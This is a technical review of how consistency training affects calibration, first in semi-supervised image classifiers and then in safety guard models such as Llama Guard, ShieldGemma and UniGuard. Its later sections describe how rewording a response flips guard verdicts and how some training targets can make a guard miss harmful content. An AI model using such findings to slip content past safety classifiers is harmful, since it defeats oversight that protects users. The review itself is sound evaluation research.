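Min-entropy also has a large gradient when predictions are uncertain. Shannon entropy, which developers sometimes minimise to make a network more decisive, has a small gradient when the classes are almost equally probable. With two classes and a top probability of 0.55, the gradient with respect to the logit has size 0.05 for Shannon entropy and 0.45 for min-entropy. A distorted copy can easily have a top probability this low, because FixMatch applies its threshold only to the lightly altered copy. Mishra and colleagues argue that the large gradient reinforces early mistakes, which the network then seldom corrects.

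They present min-entropy as a potential cause of miscalibration, and their measurements are consistent with this. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the ECE of FreeMatch, another variant with adaptive thresholds, was fairly low at the start of training and then grew. For one of the classes, logits ranged from about −7 to 10 in a network trained only on the labelled images, and from about −10 to 15 with FreeMatch. Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 show that all three pseudo-label methods were more accurate than training on the labelled images alone, but worse calibrated.

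The table gives their results with the smallest number of labelled images for each dataset. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and this sum equals the average confidence if a network is overconfident in every bin.

| Dataset and labelled images | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | FixMatch | 68.7% | 27.8% | 96.5% |
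| | FlexMatch | 71.7% | 22.0% | 93.7% |
| | FreeMatch | 76.1% | 18.3% | 94.4% |
| EuroSAT, 20 | FixMatch | 88.1% | 8.4% | 96.5% |
| | FlexMatch | 92.1% | 5.4% | 97.5% |
| | FreeMatch | 95.3% | 3.5% | 98.8% |
| STL-10, 40 | FixMatch | 83.9% | 10.3% | 94.1% |
| | FlexMatch | 86.7% | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| | FreeMatch | 85.1% | 10.5% | 95.6% |

Accuracy varies by 27 points across these networks, but implied confidence varies by only five. The networks are about 95% confident whether they are right 69% or 95% of the time, so their ECE mostly reflects their error rate.

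Hard targets do not fully explain FixMatch's overconfidence, because ordinary supervised training uses them too. Rahman and colleagues trained a network on all the CIFAR-100 labels and got an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 6.8%. FixMatch with 100 labelled images per class had an error rate of 22.9% and an ECE of 15.7%. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives an average confidence of about 87% for the supervised network and 93% for the less accurate FixMatch. Training on correct labels penalises a confident mistake on a training image, but training on a wrong pseudo-label can reward that mistake.

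Mishra and colleagues tried to remove the effect by penalising large gaps between the highest logit and the others on images where the two copies agree. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels. With 200 labelled CIFAR-100 images, the penalty lowered FixMatch's ECE from 27.8% to 21.6%, but it also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, which would account for more than half of the fall. The most striking improvement, from 10.5% to 3.7% for FreeMatch on STL-10, is doubtful because a second version of ECE that they computed for the same networks fell only from 9.4% to 8.4%.

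They also tested whether the penalty should apply only to images where the copies agree, as their analysis implies. Applying it to the other images too raised the ECE of FlexMatch and FreeMatch on CIFAR-100. But for FixMatch with 200 labelled images, it lowered ECE further, to 19.3%. The min-entropy account therefore explains most, but not all, of their results.

### Soft targets

A developer could instead train the model so that its prediction for the distorted copy matches the whole distribution it predicts for the lightly altered copy. SimMatch, a semi-supervised method of this kind, was still overconfident in tests by Mishra and colleagues. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, it had an error rate of 15.5% and an ECE of 9.6%, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. FreeMatch, which uses hard labels, had a similar error rate of 16.2% with 400 labelled images, and an implied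 confidence of 95%. A soft target copied from a confident prediction is close to a hard label, so it does little to limit the model's confidence.

Label smoothing limits the target probability. Rahman and colleagues added it to SoftMatch, a relative of FixMatch that gives pseudo-labels different weights. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labelled images per class, ECE fell from 19.6% to 7.9% and the error rate hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labelled images per class, ECE rose from 2.2% to 7.0%. That is higher than the error rate of 4.5%, so part of it must come from underconfidence. The smoothed target of 0.91 is too low for a network that is right 95.5% of the time. Smoothing therefore improved calibration where confidence far exceeded accuracy, but worsened it where the two were already close.

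However, smoothing did not always lower confidence. Mishra and colleagues applied it to images whose copies agree, using FreeMatch with 200 labelled CIFAR-100 images. The error rate rose from 23.9% to 29.1% and ECE from 18.3% to 23.6%, so the implied confidence stayed at about 94%. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained a convolutional network, but neither study shows whether this explains the different results.

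Other methods penalise disagreement between several versions of an image. Nguyen (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, uses three, with light, medium and heavy alterations. The training loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, for each pair of versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}}=D(\text{light},\text{medium})+D(\text{medium},\text{heavy})+D(\text{light},\text{heavy})$$

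The moderately altered copy serves as an intermediate step, because predictions for lightly and heavily altered copies can differ so much that matching them directly is difficult. SequenceMatch also uses images that FixMatch would discard because the network's confidence is below the threshold. For these images, the target for the heavily altered copy is a sharpened version of the network's prediction instead of a hard label.

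On ImageNet with 100,000 labelled images, ECE was 20.1% with FixMatch, 20.6% with FlexMatch and 18.1% with SequenceMatch. Nguyen concludes that SequenceMatch reduces overconfident errors and produces a well-calibrated model, though a model with an ECE of 18% is hard to describe as well calibrated. The error rate also fell, from 43.7% with FixMatch to 38.5% with SequenceMatch. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, average confidence rose from about 76% to 80%, and the lower ECE came entirely from higher accuracy.

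This result is consistent with the form of the loss, which sharpens the first distribution in each pair and applies the agreement terms only to images on which the network is already confident. The agreement terms therefore raise confidence on the other versions, whereas exact averaging lowers it in theory. The experiment can't show the effect of an agreement term alone, because SequenceMatch adds the medium version, the agreement terms and the low-confidence images together. Nguyen also did not measure how often the predicted label changed between versions.

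MixMatch, an earlier method, actually averages the network's predictions over several lightly altered copies of each image. It then sharpens the average and blends images and their labels. Mishra and colleagues found it surprisingly well calibrated and suggest that the averaging and blending may be responsible. It was also much less accurate, with an error rate of 28.8% on EuroSAT with 20 labelled images, compared with 4.7% for FreeMatch. A less accurate network can have a low ECE only if its confidence is correspondingly low, so MixMatch's confidence must have been below the 95% of the hard-label methods. No experiment has separated the effect of averaging from that of blending, or from the opposing effect of sharpening.

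### Blended images and labels

Blending, or mixup, is easier to study alone because it works with ordinary labelled data. From two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, it makes a new example:

$$\tilde x=\gamma x_i+(1-\gamma)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\gamma y_i+(1-\gamma)y_j$$

With $\gamma=0.7$, mixup overlays an image of a cat and an image of a dog and labels the result 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". It draws $\gamma$ at random from a Beta distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. At $\alpha=1$ all proportions are equally likely, and the larger share of the label averages 0.75 when the two classes differ. At $\alpha=0.2$ one image dominates most blends, and the average is 0.90.

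Mixup imposes an unusual kind of consistency, in which the prediction should change in proportion as one image turns into another instead of staying constant. This discourages extreme confidence, but the network will be underconfident on unblended images if it carries over the moderate confidence of its blended targets.

In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption. They also tested NoisyMix, which blends the network's internal features, adds noise and includes stability training, a form of consistency loss. The table shows results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. "DRO" marks their proposed additional penalty.

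| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3.3% | 75.5% | 17.6% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=0.2$ | 95.7% | 2.5% | 77.0% | 10.1% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 95.6% | 14.0% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$, with DRO | 96.0% | 7.5% | 80.8% | 7.3% |
| NoisyMix, $\alpha=0.2$ | 95.6% | 4.5% | 91.5% | 4.2% |
| NoisyMix, $\alpha=1$ | 95.6% | 20.2% | 91.5% | 20.8% |
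| NoisyMix, $\alpha=1$, with DRO | 95.7% | 8.5% | 91.7% | 7.8% |

Strong mixup raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost four points and quadrupled ECE on clean ones, to 14%. Hu and colleagues call this a trade-off between corruption robustness and calibration. They do not report the direction of the error, but because only 4.4% of clean images were misclassified, underconfidence must account for at least 9.6 of the 14 points. In a second, wider network with 28 layers, strong mixup raised clean ECE further, from 3.2% to 21.0%.

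On corrupted images, the effect on calibration depended on how accurate the network became. Standard training leaves a network overconfident on these images, so mixup reduced ECE by lowering confidence. Strong NoisyMix classified 91.5% of corrupted images correctly, and a similar drop in confidence made it underconfident on them as well. Its ECE was higher than that of standard training, even though it made about a third as many errors.

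The trade-off can be partly avoided. Weak mixup improved all four measures over standard training, although its accuracy on corrupted images was about two points lower than that of strong mixup. For NoisyMix on CIFAR-10, weak and strong mixing gave the same accuracy on corrupted images, but only strong mixing produced a high ECE. The robustness of NoisyMix on this dataset must therefore come mainly from its noise and stability training. On CIFAR-100, however, strong mixing raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.0% to 71.3% and ECE on the same images from 4.1% to 21.7%.

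NoisyMix with weak mixing is the clearest case here of robustness and calibration improving together. Compared with standard training, it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 16 points and lowered ECE by 13 points. The gain in accuracy is large enough to explain the whole fall in ECE, as it was for adversarial training in the experiments by Kireev and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues propose to keep strong mixing and correct its effect on confidence. Their penalty comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. Finding that distribution exactly is difficult, so they approximate the problem by penalising how steeply the loss changes with the input. In its simplest form, the objective is

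$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i+\rho\,\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on a blended example and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is robustness training too, since it makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image. It roughly halved the ECE of strong mixup on clean images and left corrupted accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

Strong mixup had made the network underconfident, so the penalty must have raised its confidence relative to its accuracy. With weak mixing, the penalty lowered ECE on clean images but raised it on corrupted ones in three of four comparisons. This fits the same explanation if the networks were already overconfident on the corrupted images.

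The case for the penalty is weaker because every figure comes from a single training run and Hu and colleagues did not compare the penalty with temperature scaling. They cite earlier work that found limits to recalibrating mixup-trained networks after training, so the outcome of such a comparison is not obvious. Even with the penalty, strong mixup had twice the clean ECE of standard training.

### Mixup as a correction for hard pseudo-labels

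If hard pseudo-labels raise confidence and mixup lowers it, combining them might bring confidence closer to accuracy. But blending two images with wrong pseudo-labels trains the network on two errors at once. CalibrateMix, the method of Rahman and colleagues, avoids this by always blending a labelled image with a pseudo-labelled one.

CalibrateMix also pairs easy images with hard ones. During training, it keeps a running average of each image's logit margin, using the pseudo-label where there is no true label, and counts images above their batch's median as easy. It then blends easy labelled images with hard pseudo-labelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy pseudo-labelled ones, choosing pairs that the network treats as dissimilar. The easy image keeps the blended label fairly reliable, while the hard one adds uncertainty.

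The table shows FixMatch on CIFAR-100, with the error rate in brackets. Random mixup blends any two images, labelled or not.

| Labelled images per class | FixMatch alone | With random mixup | With CalibrateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.9% (44.5%) | 38.1% (50.5%) | 35.4% (44.1%) |
| 25 | 21.2% (29.9%) | 14.8% (27.2%) | 12.7% (28.3%) |
| 100 | 15.7% (22.9%) | 8.7% (20.8%) | 8.7% (22.3%) |

With 25 labelled images per class, CalibrateMix lowered ECE by 8.5 points and raised accuracy by only 1.5, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. Random mixup achieved three quarters of that reduction with a lower error rate, and with 100 images per class it matched CalibrateMix. CalibrateMix's careful pairing mattered most with four images per class, where random mixup did damage, but even there it only prevented the damage and left the original overconfidence almost unchanged. Blending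 two labels softens the target but can't correct a wrong pseudo-label.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, where ECE fell from 9.4% to 8.5% and the error rate did not change. Results for FlexMatch are hard to interpret because its reported ECE on CIFAR-100 with 25 labelled images per class (29.5%) is higher than its error rate (27.7%), which overconfidence alone can't cause.

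### Augmentation combined with averaging

Combining methods that lower confidence can also lower it too far, as happened in Rahaman and Thiery's ensembles of mixup-trained networks. The strong mixup network in the experiments by Hu and colleagues would also be a poor candidate for averaging. If it is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence on clean images is already only about 82%, while its accuracy is 96%.

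The same caution applies when an operator takes a network trained with strong augmentation and averages its predictions over several altered copies of an input. A temperature fitted to single predictions no longer suits the averaged score, so the operator should recalibrate that score.

### Results by training target

The table compares the main results, all from image classifiers, and marks those from before 2025 as history. The semi-supervised studies report accuracy but not whether the consistency loss made their networks more robust or consistent.

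| Method and source | Target | Robustness or consistency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch; Mishra and colleagues, history | Hard label from the network's own prediction | No comparison | Higher than with the labelled images alone |
| MixMatch; Mishra and colleagues, history | Averaged and sharpened prediction, then blended | No comparison | Low, with much lower accuracy |
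| SequenceMatch; Nguyen, history | Hard or sharpened prediction, shared by three versions | No comparison | 20.1% to 18.1% on ImageNet, in line with higher accuracy |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$; Hu and colleagues | Blend of two true labels | Corrupted accuracy up from 75.5% to 79.3% | Clean: 3.3% to 14.0%; corrupted: 17.6% to 12.4% |
| NoisyMix, $\alpha=0.2$; Hu and colleagues | Weak blend of true labels, with noise and a consistency loss | Corrupted accuracy up from 75.5% to 91.5% | Clean: 3.3% to 4.5%; corrupted: 17.6% to 4.2% |
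| CalibrateMix on FixMatch; Rahman and colleagues | Blend of a true label and a pseudo-label | No comparison | CIFAR-100: 21.2% to 12.7% with 25 labels per class, almost unchanged with 4 |

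## Experiments with paraphrase training of guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos claim a two-way link between consistency and calibration. They trained six guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, without using safety labels. ECE fell on average, but the evidence that consistency training improves calibration is mixed, because ECE fell in the four models that started badly overconfident and rose in the two that started fairly well calibrated. In the other direction, they found that temperature scaling lowered some label flip rates.

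### Models, paraphrases and training

The six models are Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). Each model receives a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, with instructions to judge only the response.

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, produced the test material by answering prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and rewording each answer. It also judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. In an earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, the same researchers used paraphrases to expose the inconsistency but did not train any model to remove it.

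Before training, the flip rate depended on the original's safety score. Across models, it ranged from 36% to 75% for originals that scored 0.25 or less, and from 24% to 83% for those between 0.25 and 0.75. It was below 1% for those that scored 0.75 or more. Several rates are round percentages such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that some groups contained few originals.

A refusal can have a high average safety score and still be scored badly on rare prompts. The 8B Llama Guard gave the human-written refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976 across prompts, but on one prompt the refusal's score differed by 0.988 from that of a standard refusal.

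Pinneri and Louizos selected paraphrase sets for training partly by the variance of their scores. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The additions had rank 1, the smallest possible, for the larger models and rank 2 for the smaller ones. Training lasted four passes over the data.

### One paraphrase set and three targets

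Pinneri and Louizos compared three targets for their consistency loss: the mean, the median, and a "skew-aware" target of their own. To find the skew-aware target, they convert the scores to logits and compute Bowley's skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$B=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

If a few high scores skew the set of scores to the right, the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If a few low scores skew it to the left, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. For roughly symmetric sets, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

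Suppose five wordings of a response have safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The quartiles are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90, with logits of −1.39, −0.41 and 2.20. The skewness is 0.45, so the set is skewed to the right.

| Target | Value | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | Safe | 0.51 |
| Median | 0.40 | Unsafe | 0.60 |
| Skew-aware | 0.20 | Unsafe | 0.80 |

The average confidence in the five original decisions is 0.83. The mean target lowers it sharply, as in the earlier averaging calculations, but the skew-aware target barely changes it. Therefore, if skew-aware training makes a model much less confident, averaging is unlikely to be the reason.

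The training target that Pinneri and Louizos call conservative can also raise safety scores. If a guard model scores five paraphrases of a response at 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the scores are skewed to the left and the target is 0.80. If the response is harmful and the model recognised this only in the two lowest-scoring paraphrases, training teaches it to miss the harm in those too.

### ECE before and after training

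Pinneri and Louizos measured calibration on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot responses with human safety labels. The table shows each model's ECE before training and after training with each target.

| Model | Before | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.249 | 0.183 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.423 |
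| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.489 | 0.444 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.2730 | 0.2727 | 0.2871 | 0.2419 |

The largest fall is about 35%, for Llama Guard 1B, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 40%. ECE nearly doubled in the smaller Granite Guardian and rose by almost half in the larger one. These increases contradict Pinneri and Louizos's statement that training "maintains" the good calibration of the Granite models.

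Llama Guard 1B's ECE fell because its accuracy rose and its confidence dropped. In a second set of results, which differs slightly from the table, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.6% and ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.186. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from 0.970 to 0.902, so higher accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.10 fall in ECE and lower confidence for about 0.07. Pinneri and Louizos do not report this split, which is calculated from their figures. On the same assumption, lower confidence accounts for 71% to 78% of the fall in the other three overconfident models.

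The Granite models became underconfident. Their best temperatures were 1.13 and 0.96 before training, so neither model needed much correction, but fell to 0.75 and 0.57 afterward, both below 1. Lowering confidence therefore helped the overconfident models and harmed the others, as theory predicts.

### A shift towards "unsafe"

Training may have improved accuracy partly by making the models readier to label responses unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos report both accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one class. Together these determine how many correct decisions fall into each class, because

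$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E}$$

where $TP$ is the share of all responses that the model correctly assigns to the F1 class, and $E$ is the error rate. For Llama Guard 1B, $TP$ fell from 41.4% to 39.1%, while correct decisions in the other class rose from 27.0% to 32.4%. The same calculation gives a shift in the same direction for all six models. If the F1 class is "safe", which fits the way the models' scores run, every model became better at catching unsafe responses and worse at recognising safe ones.

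Raising the threshold above 0.5 would have a similar effect without any training. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain in accuracy proves that what the model has learned has changed, because redistributing probabilities cannot change labels. This is true of temperature scaling, but adding a constant to every logit can change labels. They did not test this simpler correction, so it is unclear how much of the gain required paraphrase training.

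A downward shift in safety scores could also explain the lower confidence, since it makes a model less certain about every response it still labels safe. One example for the 8B Llama Guard shows such a shift. Before training, the model scored a disparaging sentence about women in computer science at 0.94 and a paraphrase at 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40. The gap between the two wordings stayed at 0.04, and the improvement came entirely from the lower scores.

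### Flip rates and ECE under different targets

If greater consistency caused better calibration, the target that produced the fewest flips should also have produced the lowest ECE. The table shows ECE and the flip rate for ambiguous originals (those scored between 0.25 and 0.75), each averaged over three models.

| Models | Target | Flip rate, ambiguous | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Before training | 52.3% | 0.275 |
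| | Mean | 13.8% | 0.265 |
| | Median | 30.6% | 0.280 |
| | Skew-aware | 28.7% | 0.251 |
| Smaller | Before training | 59.0% | 0.271 |
| | Mean | 3.2% | 0.281 |
| | Median | 12.0% | 0.294 |
| | Skew-aware | 31.7% | 0.232 |

In the smaller models, training on the mean almost eliminated these flips, yet ECE rose slightly. Skew-aware training left ten times as many flips but gave a lower ECE. The gain in consistency therefore does not predict the change in calibration.

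Pinneri and Louizos offer a reason to discount the mean target's low flip rates. In some models, the mean target raised scores so much that no original remained in the "confidently unsafe" group. A model that labels nearly everything safe rarely flips its label, whether or not it is calibrated. This explanation supports their choice of target, but it also means that consistency alone is not enough to improve calibration.

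With mean targets, ECE fell in all four overconfident models and rose in both Granite models, which left the average unchanged. This pattern agrees with the averaging calculations, but scores also shifted upward, so averaging was not the only process involved.

The evidence is also limited because Pinneri and Louizos measured consistency (flip rates) on paraphrased ToxiGen responses but calibration (ECE) on BeaverTails responses that were not paraphrased. They report a single ECE for each model and target, with no range across repeated training runs, so small differences may be noise.

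### Comparison with temperature scaling

Since most of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence, temperature scaling is an obvious alternative. The table shows ECE under skew-aware training, with and without temperature scaling. The fitted temperature is in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, scaled | Trained | Trained, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 (5.00) | 0.186 | 0.120 (2.82) |
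| Llama Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 (5.00) | 0.182 | 0.118 (3.22) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 (5.00) | 0.428 | 0.220 (5.00) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 (5.00) | 0.444 | 0.237 (5.00) |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 (1.13) | 0.090 | 0.073 (0.75) |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 (0.96) | 0.130 | 0.045 (0.57) |

Scaling alone gave a lower ECE than training alone in all six models, though the difference was small for Llama Guard. Pinneri and Louizos nevertheless describe the trained models as comparable to or better than the scaled ones. Training has the advantage of needing no safety labels.

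Combining the two methods gave the lowest ECE in five of the six models. The exception was the smaller Granite Guardian, which had its lowest ECE with neither method applied. In the other five, training therefore seems to improve calibration beyond what scaling alone can achieve.

Pinneri and Louizos capped the temperature at 5.0, and half of the fitted values equal this limit, including those of all four overconfident models before training. A higher temperature might have lowered the ECE of these models further, so the cap weakens the baseline in four of the five cases where the combination beat scaling alone. Only the two Granite models allow a comparison unaffected by the cap. In these models, training before scaling lowered ECE from 0.087 to 0.045 in the larger one and raised it from 0.056 to 0.073 in the smaller one.

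An inaccurate model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are of little use. Before training, ShieldGemma 2B labelled only 47.8% of BeaverTails responses correctly. A very high temperature would bring its confidence in every decision close to 0.5 and reduce ECE to about 0.02, far below any value in its row of the table. The scores would then be almost useless for deciding which responses to check.

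### Label flips at the threshold

The confidence groups are also a poor guide to whether training reduced flips overall, because training moves originals from one group to another. The average flip rate that Pinneri and Louizos report gives each group equal weight, however few originals it holds. They also divide the originals at the 0.5 threshold:

| Model | Original scored unsafe, before | After | Original scored safe, before | After |
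|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

After paraphrase training, label flips fell in all six models when the original text scored unsafe, but rose in five of them when it scored safe. A downward shift in scores would explain the increase, because it would bring safe originals closer to the threshold.

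The overall flip rate depends on how many originals the model scores as safe and how many as unsafe. Suppose that the 8B Llama Guard scored 2% of originals as unsafe before training and 10% after. Its overall flip rate would then have risen from 1.7% to 6.4%, even though the rate for originals scored unsafe fell. These shares are invented, but without the real ones we cannot tell from the table whether the total number of flips fell.

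Results for unfamiliar styles follow a similar pattern. Pinneri and Louizos tested responses rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which appeared in training. Flips fell in all six models for confidently unsafe originals but rose in three models for confidently safe ones. In the larger Granite Guardian, the flip rate for confidently safe originals rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

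Newer guard models may need less correction. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a preregistered test of guards that monitor AI agents. Rewording in English changed their verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond a placebo rate, which reflects the guards' own noise. This study pools results over paraphrases, while Pinneri and Louizos count an original as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips. If each of 15 paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping, 54% of originals would have at least one flip. The low figure in the newer study therefore doesn't by itself contradict the high ones in the older study.

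### Errors in the paraphrase filter

Some of the measured flips may be correct responses to a change in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's judgment on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted had a rating of at least 4, the threshold they used for equivalence. Of the 108 wrongly accepted pairs, 90 were near misses with ratings between 3 and 4.

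A stricter filter, which accepted only pairs for which Qwen's confidence was at least 0.98, raised precision to 92% but found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The main text cites a precision of over 90% on high-similarity pairs, but this figure does not describe the filter at its ordinary setting.

Near misses matter because a small change in wording can alter whether a sentence is harmful. One accepted paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in." into "Prevent any unauthorized access." The 8B Llama Guard scored the first at 0.21 and the second at 0.90. The word "unauthorized" adds a legitimate reason for keeping people out, so different scores may be appropriate. Training brought the scores to 0.12 and 0.44, and the smaller gap counts as an improvement in consistency. If the sentences should be scored differently, ECE might not reveal the damage, as in the earlier example of rewordings that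 lost their unsafe content.

Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that they used few benchmarks and that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic traits. They call for tests on human-written text from unfamiliar domains. They measured accuracy and calibration only on BeaverTails, where ShieldGemma's accuracy of about 48% suggests that the model's definition of harm poorly matches the benchmark's labels. They limit their claims to natural rewording and did not test attacks. There is no known independent replication.

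### Separating agreement from calibration in UniGuard

A newer experiment separates the effect of agreement from the effect of a direct calibration penalty. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on different formats of the same safety case. For example, a plan to leak private data might appear as a user's request, a chatbot's answer, a longer conversation, a log of one AI agent using tools, or a log of several agents working together. These formats differ far more than paraphrases do, so the experiment tests a broader form of consistency.

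Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model write the missing formats, which produced about 8,500 examples. They then trained Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model, with three losses, including ordinary classification with safety labels and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss draws the model's internal representations of the same case together and pushes representations of different cases apart.

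The third loss pulls confidence towards "group reliability". For example $i$, let $c_i$ be the confidence in the predicted label, and let $r_i$ be the average probability that the model gives to the true label on other formats of the case. If the two differ by more than 0.05, the example incurs a penalty of

$$w\,\big(|c_i-r_i|-0.05\big)^2$$

where the weight $w$ is 0.2 when confidence is above reliability and 0.1 when it is below. Smaller differences cost nothing. If confidence is 0.95 and reliability 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two values are exchanged, it is 0.009. Overconfidence costs twice as much because a confident mistake can let harm through, whereas an uncertain decision can go to a human reviewer.

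This loss penalises consistent errors, unlike that of Pinneri and Louizos. A model that gives the wrong label to every format at a confidence of 0.95 has a reliability of 0.05, so its penalty is 0.1445. But reliability is a model output and can be wrong. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.70 in every format, confidence and reliability agree and the penalty is zero, even though every decision is right. The estimate is also noisy because each training batch contains only two formats of a case, so reliability normally comes from a single other example.

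Pham and colleagues tested the model on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains long logs of agents using tools. In PolicyGuardBench, the model judges whether an agent broke a stated policy, and in DynaBench it does the same for dialogues with changing rules. The table gives averages over the three.

| Training losses | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 55.7 | 32.8% |
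| With contrastive loss | 69.2 | 30.0% |
| With calibration loss | 48.2 | 8.4% |
| With both | 68.7 | 7.9% |

The contrastive loss raised F1 by 13.5 points but lowered ECE by only three points overall. ECE fell by 12 points on ATBench, stayed level on PolicyGuardBench and rose by three points on DynaBench. The calibration loss cut ECE by about three quarters with or without the contrastive loss, so in this experiment good calibration came from training for it directly.

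The comparison is limited because the contrastive loss aligns internal representations, and Pham and colleagues did not report how often labels differ between formats. They found that an example's nearest neighbour was another format of the same case 43% of the time with the contrastive loss, compared with 18% without it. They also tried a consistency loss that pulls each prediction towards the average for its case, similar to the mean target of Pinneri and Louizos. They reported F1 but not ECE for this variant, so the most direct comparison is missing.

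Temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 18.5%, against 7.9% for the calibration loss. Both methods used the same collection of synthetic cases, so a single temperature seems to have transferred less well to new formats. Better calibration also made confidence thresholds more reliable. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that accepted at least 80% of decisions on their development data. On the new benchmarks, it accepted 73% to 78% of decisions from the model trained with the calibration loss, but only 34% to 42% from the model trained without it. The smaller accepted group had a higher F1, but most cases were sent to review.

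UniGuard training had little effect on ordinary prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard's ECE on BeaverTails rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. Its initial ECE was far below the 26% to 28% of the Llama Guard models on the same benchmark, so lower confidence would probably harm a model like this, as it did Granite Guardian. Pham and colleagues caution that their synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones, and they do not claim that the results extend to new kinds of harm.

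### Paraphrase training with labels in a medical model

Other evidence on paraphrase training and calibration comes from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With a consistency loss alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance, so they added a loss for the correct answer. With both losses, the share of answers that flipped between paraphrases fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions, and accuracy changed little, from 84.2% to 82.3%.

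The same researchers measured calibration in a second study, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026). The training data came from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and PadChest comes from a different hospital.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Before training | 78.7% | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| | After training | 91.4% | 0.111 | 0.075 |
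| MIMIC-CXR | Before training | 84.7% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| | After training | 80.6% | 0.109 | 0.127 |

On PadChest, the share of questions with at least one flip fell from 74% to 13%, and both accuracy and ECE improved. But only 8.6% of the trained model's answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.086 of its ECE of 0.111, and the model must have been underconfident on some answers. Temperature scaling then reduced ECE to 0.036, a larger reduction than training had produced.

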